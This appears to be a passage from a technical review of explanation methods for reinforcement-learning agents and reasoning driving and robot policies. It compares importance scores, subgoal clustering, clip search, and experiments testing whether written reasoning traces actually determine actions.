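The same difficulty can arise between agents. StateMask explains each agent in a team separately while holding the others fixed, so if two robots each bring a key, it can rate both trips as unimportant. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the approach to several agents, which share information about masked states as they explore. Sharing could help if each agent's mask takes account of what the others have masked, but each robot's trip would still look unnecessary in any test that disturbs one robot at a time.

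### What the random action adds

In the fidelity test, the game continues from wherever the random actions lead, so every later state is one the game can produce, unlike a screen with blurred or masked pixels. But some of these states may be unlike any the agent saw in training, so it may play badly from them even though a competent player would easily recover.

A fall in reward therefore combines two effects, the loss of what the original action achieved and the agent's failure to cope with the new situation. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, each of the humanoid's actions consists of 17 numbers that control its body. Random values could unbalance it at many points, including those where a small change of course would have done no harm. A researcher could separate the two effects by letting a stronger agent take over after the disturbance. If the stronger agent still loses, the original action was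 probably needed.

What counts as "important" also depends on which action replaces the agent's. A random chess move is usually terrible, so a forced recapture that any beginner would find gets a high score. For AlphaZero's bishop move to g5, the useful comparison is with the natural move to e3. Almost any random move would be worse than both, so a high score wouldn't show what was special about g5. Replacing the agent's action with its second choice, or with a weaker player's choice, would come closer to measuring what a person means by "important".

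### Subgoals along the agent's usual routes

A researcher can also look for states that an agent's routes have in common, instead of measuring what happens when an action goes wrong. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) presents a method called Strategic State eXplanation, which groups states into clusters and picks out "strategic states" in each cluster that serve as intermediate goals.

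The method starts with the probability that the agent, following its policy, moves from one state to another in a single step, and gives each move a length of −log(probability). Adding these lengths along a route corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route between two states is the most likely one. States that the agent often passes between end up in the same cluster. A state also tends to join a cluster if many of the likely routes out of the cluster pass through it.

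Within a cluster Φ, the method chooses strategic states g₁, …, gₘ to maximise

Σ C(gᵢ, Φ) − λ Σ max[γ(gᵢ, gⱼ), γ(gⱼ, gᵢ)],

where C counts the likely routes out of the cluster that pass through a state, γ is the probability of the most likely route between two states, and the second sum runs over pairs. The first term favours exits that the agent uses often. The second spreads the strategic states out, and λ sets how much that matters.

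In a grid world with four rooms, the clusters roughly match the rooms and the strategic states are the doorways. The resulting explanation is that the agent heads for a doorway, preferring the one that leads to the goal room. A method that groups states by the action taken produces scattered patches, because the agent moves "up" in parts of every room. When there are too many states to list, the strategic-state method considers only those within a fixed number of moves of the current state, so it can't identify subgoals farther away.

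Luss and colleagues ran a user study of which explanations help people predict the agent's behaviour, and they report that theirs led to a better understanding of the policy. This is a more demanding test than the one in *StateMask*, where Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of a penalty shootout and asked them which method's critical steps best matched their intuition. For a nearly optimal agent, 71% chose StateMask, and for a weaker one, 59% did. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their method helps people understand the policy, but matching intuition is what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, not faithfulness.

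Predicting where the agent will go doesn't show that it has the doorway as a subgoal either. The doorways are the only way from one room to the next, so an agent that had learned to follow the left-hand wall would also pass through them. The method uses only the policy's movements between states, so it would describe the wall-follower as heading for doorways too. Opening a new gap in the wall would help distinguish these explanations. An agent with the old doorway as its subgoal should still walk to it, one that computes routes to the goal should use the gap if that route is shorter, and a wall-follower should take whichever opening it reaches first.

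### When a decision mattered and why the agent made it

In one game of Connect 4, StateMask marks the agent's first move and its last two as the most important. Cheng and colleagues explain why the first move matters by citing an analysis of the game that shows the advantage of starting in the centre column, so the reason comes from human knowledge of Connect 4, not from the mask.

In StarCraft II, the method gives high scores to the early steps, in which the agent gathers resources and constructs buildings, and low scores to the final attack. By then the enemy army is gone, and the agent's units attack automatically even if it does nothing. The scores show only that the early steps affected the result. An opportunity chain would also show that the buildings make the attack possible.

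The mask network learns from the agent's actions and rewards, so it can't distinguish two agents that act alike for different reasons. Temporal Policy Decomposition has the same limitation. To tell such agents apart, researchers have to examine the agents' own networks.

Importance scores can still show researchers where to look. Patching and similar experiments take many runs for each position, so they are better used on decisive steps than on moments when any action would do. But the scores could also lead researchers to skip actions that have a backup, such as taking the first of two keys, which may be where a plan is easiest to miss.

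### Searching recorded play

Researchers can also let the user choose which moments to examine. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) searches a library of recorded play for clips that match a user's description. The user uses menus to set conditions for the start of the clip, its end and what happens in between. In a driving simulation, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the car begins in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind a car.

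The system translates each query into temporal logic, a formal language for expressing that something happens always, never or at some point, and checks the clips against the resulting formula. The driving version allows 30,000 queries, and the version for Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, allows almost 11 billion. A domain expert chooses the conditions in the menus, so users can't ask about a feature that the expert left out.

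In one user study, people without specialist knowledge learned to write and understand queries. In another, people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faults in agents with the system than with a fixed summary of the agent's play. Amitai and colleagues also observed that participants used the clips to form hypotheses and to confirm or reject them.

Clips record what the agent did, so there is no surrogate model that could misrepresent it. But clips don't show why the agent acted, so the viewer has to guess. For example, the Frogger agent sometimes hops backwards for no obvious purpose. A viewer might guess that it is avoiding a car ahead, then look for clips where it hops backwards even though the road ahead is clear. If there are any, avoiding a car ahead can't be the whole explanation. But finding none wouldn't rule out other explanations that fit the same recordings.

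The library also limits which explanations a user can test. If every recorded room had a door, a search for a room with a key and no door would return nothing, and someone would have to build that room and run the agent in it.

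## Robots and vehicles that write out their reasoning before acting

Some newer robots and self-driving cars are controlled by policies called vision-language-action models. Given camera images and an instruction, these policies write a few sentences of reasoning, known as a trace, before they output an action. The action is usually a short series of movements or a path to drive along.

A trace can put subgoals in order, mention an expected event or give the reason for rejecting an alternative, all of which a static concept leaves out. The rule "keyhole in view, so go left" was the same for the room with a door and the room with a chest, whereas "fetch the key, then open the door" applies only to the room with the door. But unlike the second stage of a concept-based policy, the stage that produces the action usually receives the images too, so it can choose an action from them without using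 the plan.

### Mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues divide a driving trace into a scene description z₁, a justification of the move z₂, and a manoeuvre z₃. The manoeuvre consists of a label for speed, such as "yield", and a label for steering, such as "lane keeping". The action a is a path of 24 points covering the next six seconds. In an ordinary reasoning policy, every stage can use the observation o and everything written so far. In the faithful policy that Foutter and colleagues define, each stage depends only on the one before:

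π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃).

A policy is mechanistically faithful if the observation affects the action only through the written reasoning trace. Under this definition, if a researcher overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the trace, the car should turn right, even though the image still shows that it should drive straight on. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the observation, trace and action agree with one another, which an observer can judge without intervening.

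Taken literally, the mechanistic definition is too strict for driving. The labels allow fewer than 100 combinations, and "lane keeping" requires a different path on a bend than on a straight road, so the last stage also needs the image. A fairer requirement is that the trace determines the type of manoeuvre, with the exact path depending on the image.

### Turning consistency into a reward

Foutter and colleagues consider interventions on the trace generally impractical to optimise directly, so they train for agreement instead, checking five pairs: image and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. They state in a proposition that a mechanistically faithful policy passes all five checks if the judge is perfect. They add that passing does not guarantee faithfulness, because a policy can write a fully consistent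 trace but compute its action in some other way.

To automate the checks, they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 examples, then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to predict the labels. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples, was 87%. The reward for the driving policy is

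r = −ADE + Σ log Pₑ + r_format,

where ADE is the average distance between the planned points and the path the human driver took, Pₑ is Pinocchio's probability that pair e is consistent, and the last term penalises badly formed output. The logarithm makes a single inconsistency expensive. Five pairs at 0.9 contribute −0.53, but if one of them drops to 0.01, the total falls to −5.03.

The researchers applied this reward to a planner that had already learned from annotated examples, using about 100,000 driving scenarios from the United States. They trained four other versions from the same starting point. One reward counted only the accuracy of the path. In another, a language model scored how well the output matched a reference trace and path. A third favoured traces that made the planner's own path more probable. The fourth, called ADE-Swap, favoured paths that were more probable after the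 planner's own trace than after traces written for other manoeuvres. These are the results on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany:

| Reward | Path error (m) | All five pairs consistent | Justification fits path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Match to reference | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Trace predicts path | 5.55 | 25.0% | 38.0% |
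| ADE-Swap | 4.20 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio gave the most consistent output, but its path error was about 4% higher than with the accuracy reward. The reference reward grounded the scene description in the image better, scoring 76.9% against 69.2%.

### Agreement without influence

The trace and the path can agree because both respond to the same road. A planner that detects a red light may write "stop at the light" and separately plot a path that stops there. This may explain why, in the table, rewarding path accuracy alone raised consistency from 27.7% to 43.4%, even though that reward didn't score the trace. Training may instead have strengthened the link between trace and path, or it may simply have made the path correct more often, and so more likely to match a sensible trace.

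The consistency score has other weaknesses. Gemini supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from and also graded the final planners, so part of the gain may come from fitting Gemini's judgments. Gemini's instructions count a vague justification as consistent with any path, so a planner could improve its score by writing less specific reasons. For the second pair, the instructions tell Gemini to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description, so the labels don't test whether the justification is consistent with that description.

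Agreement between stages is also not strictly necessary for faithfulness. Suppose a planner detects a stopped van that isn't there, writes that a van blocks the lane, and brakes because of what it wrote. The trace determines the action but fails the check against the image. The proof relies on the assumption that a stage that depends on the previous one must also agree with it in meaning.

As one kind of intervention, Foutter and colleagues edited 66 German scenes to add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, and used Gemini to judge whether each planner's reasoning and path responded. On the strictest measure, which requires the two responses to fit each other and the hazard, the Pinocchio planner succeeded in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia, in three (4.6%). These counts are too small to show that either planner is better. The Pinocchio planner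 also changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes but clearly identified the hazard in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the path therefore responded to something that the trace described vaguely or not at all, which suggests that the image influenced the action without going through the trace.

Editing the image can't show whether the path depends on the trace, because adding a cyclist may change each independently. The decisive test is to edit the trace, hold the observation fixed and see whether the action changes to match. Foutter and colleagues report no such test of their finished planner, although it writes its trace as text before it outputs the path. ADE-Swap uses traces from other manoeuvres, but only to calculate a reward during training. The planner trained with ADE-Swap may depend on its trace more than the Pinocchio planner does, despite its lower consistency score.

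### Replacing the trace of a driving model

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test on other driving models in a simulator, replacing the reasoning trace and keeping all other inputs the same. As a control, they put each model's own trace through the same procedure, and the predicted paths did not change.

ORION, a model trained on data from the same simulator, had the best agreement between trace and action. When it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane, its trace matched its action 92% of the time, compared with 13% for Alpamayo 1.5. But ORION's actions didn't follow the meaning of its trace. On an empty road, inserting a trace from a moment when ORION had braked shortened its predicted travel over three seconds by 0.437 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened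 it by 0.846 m.

An experiment that recorded only whether the action changed would have counted ORION's trace as influential. *Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a measure with this limitation. It makes a robot act after only the first few steps of its reasoning and treats a larger change in the action as a sign of greater faithfulness.

Alpamayo 1.5, which Nvidia trained with reinforcement learning to make its reasoning and actions agree, did respond to the meaning of the traces. On the empty road, a trace about a car ahead shortened its predicted travel over two seconds by 0.391 m, and a trace about accelerating lengthened it by 0.083 m. When the trace about a car was inserted continuously, the vehicle was 20.1 m behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Its agreement score is low partly because it slows down early and keeps writing that it should slow down when it has almost stopped.

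On another route, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it didn't finish in any of its four trials. When the researchers inserted a trace about accelerating, it finished every time. This is a real case of the van problem, because the original traces were wrong about the road but helped to determine how the car drove.

The influence of the trace also depended on what the cameras showed. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle on the road and inserted a trace that described the road as clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a stationary car. Nvidia trained the model on real roads, and the researchers warn that unfamiliar simulated images probably exaggerate the effect of the text. The effect was three to five times smaller in an earlier version, Alpamayo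 R1. The researchers attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but the newer version also has a stronger language model and more training data.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) improved Alpamayo 1.5's traces without changing its driving policy. As the model wrote, a second model steered it towards words more likely to lead to correct reasoning. The share of correct traces rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32. Across all 888 clips, they fell only from 144 to 136, which isn't statistically significant. These totals imply that collisions in the easier clips rose from 98 to 104.

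Driving scores alone are a poor guide to whether a model's written reasoning affects its actions. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning planned worse than a version trained only on examples, and took this as evidence that training had failed to link reasoning to planning. But a model can also perform badly because it follows its reasoning. Shao et al. (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found that written reasoning strongly influences decisions when it lies on the path to the action, and that it can make stronger models perform worse.

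### Replacing a robot arm's plan

*DeepThinkVLA* (2025) presents a robot-arm policy of the same name, which writes a step-by-step plan and then outputs several movements at once. Karnik and colleagues tested the version trained with reinforcement learning, which was meant to strengthen the link between reasoning and action. They replaced its traces throughout the same 100 simulated episodes:

| Trace | Tasks completed |
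|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Actions reversed ("grasp" becomes "release") | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The text had some effect, since the gripper commands differed from the original run in 19% to 27% of the edited blocks of movement. But neither correct reasoning nor reversed instructions measurably changed how close the arm came to its target.

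Karnik and colleagues also compared what the policy wrote about grasping and releasing with what the gripper did next. The gripper moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time, in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time, and by no more than 2 mm the remaining 76.1% of the time. Some of the cases with little or no movement may be harmless, because an arm that plans to grasp a bowl may first have to reach it, but that explanation fits the opposite movements less well.

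A different experiment on DeepThinkVLA seems to contradict these results. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, used ten tasks set in one scene, so that only the instruction determined what the robot should do. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the trace or both, and ran 600 episodes per condition:

| Instruction | Trace | Tasks completed |
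|---|---|---|
| Correct | Policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct | 59.3% |

With the same wrong instruction, supplying the correct trace raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. The images were compatible with every task, so only the trace identified the right goal. The remaining gap was 38.0 points, much larger than the 5 to 15 points Trinh and colleagues had predicted because they expected the trace to carry nearly all the information about the target.

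The two studies are compatible if the policy relies on its trace mainly for information it can't get elsewhere. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the policy could act correctly without the trace. In Trinh and colleagues' three other task sets, where the scene reveals more of the goal, swapping objects in the trace lowered performance by only 3.2 to 6.2 points. An effect that small could easily go unnoticed in 100 episodes. The policies may also differ, because Trinh and colleagues describe theirs only as the released version and don't say whether it was trained with reinforcement learning.

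### The order of the steps

The object swap shows that a trace can determine which object the robot acts on, but not that the robot follows a plan. According to Karnik and colleagues, Trinh and colleagues found that the actions are sensitive to the objects named in the trace but not to its sequential structure. This may be because DeepThinkVLA writes a new trace after every ten simulation steps. Each trace is replaced before its later steps are due, so the model needs only the next movement from it.

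A later step can still affect the present action. A person picks up a mug by the handle to drink from it, but may hold it by the rim to put it on a high shelf. To test a robot for this, a researcher could leave "pick up the mug" unchanged, replace only the step that follows, and see whether the grip changes. These studies replace whole traces, reorder them, or change a type of claim wherever it appears, so they don't isolate the effect of a later step.
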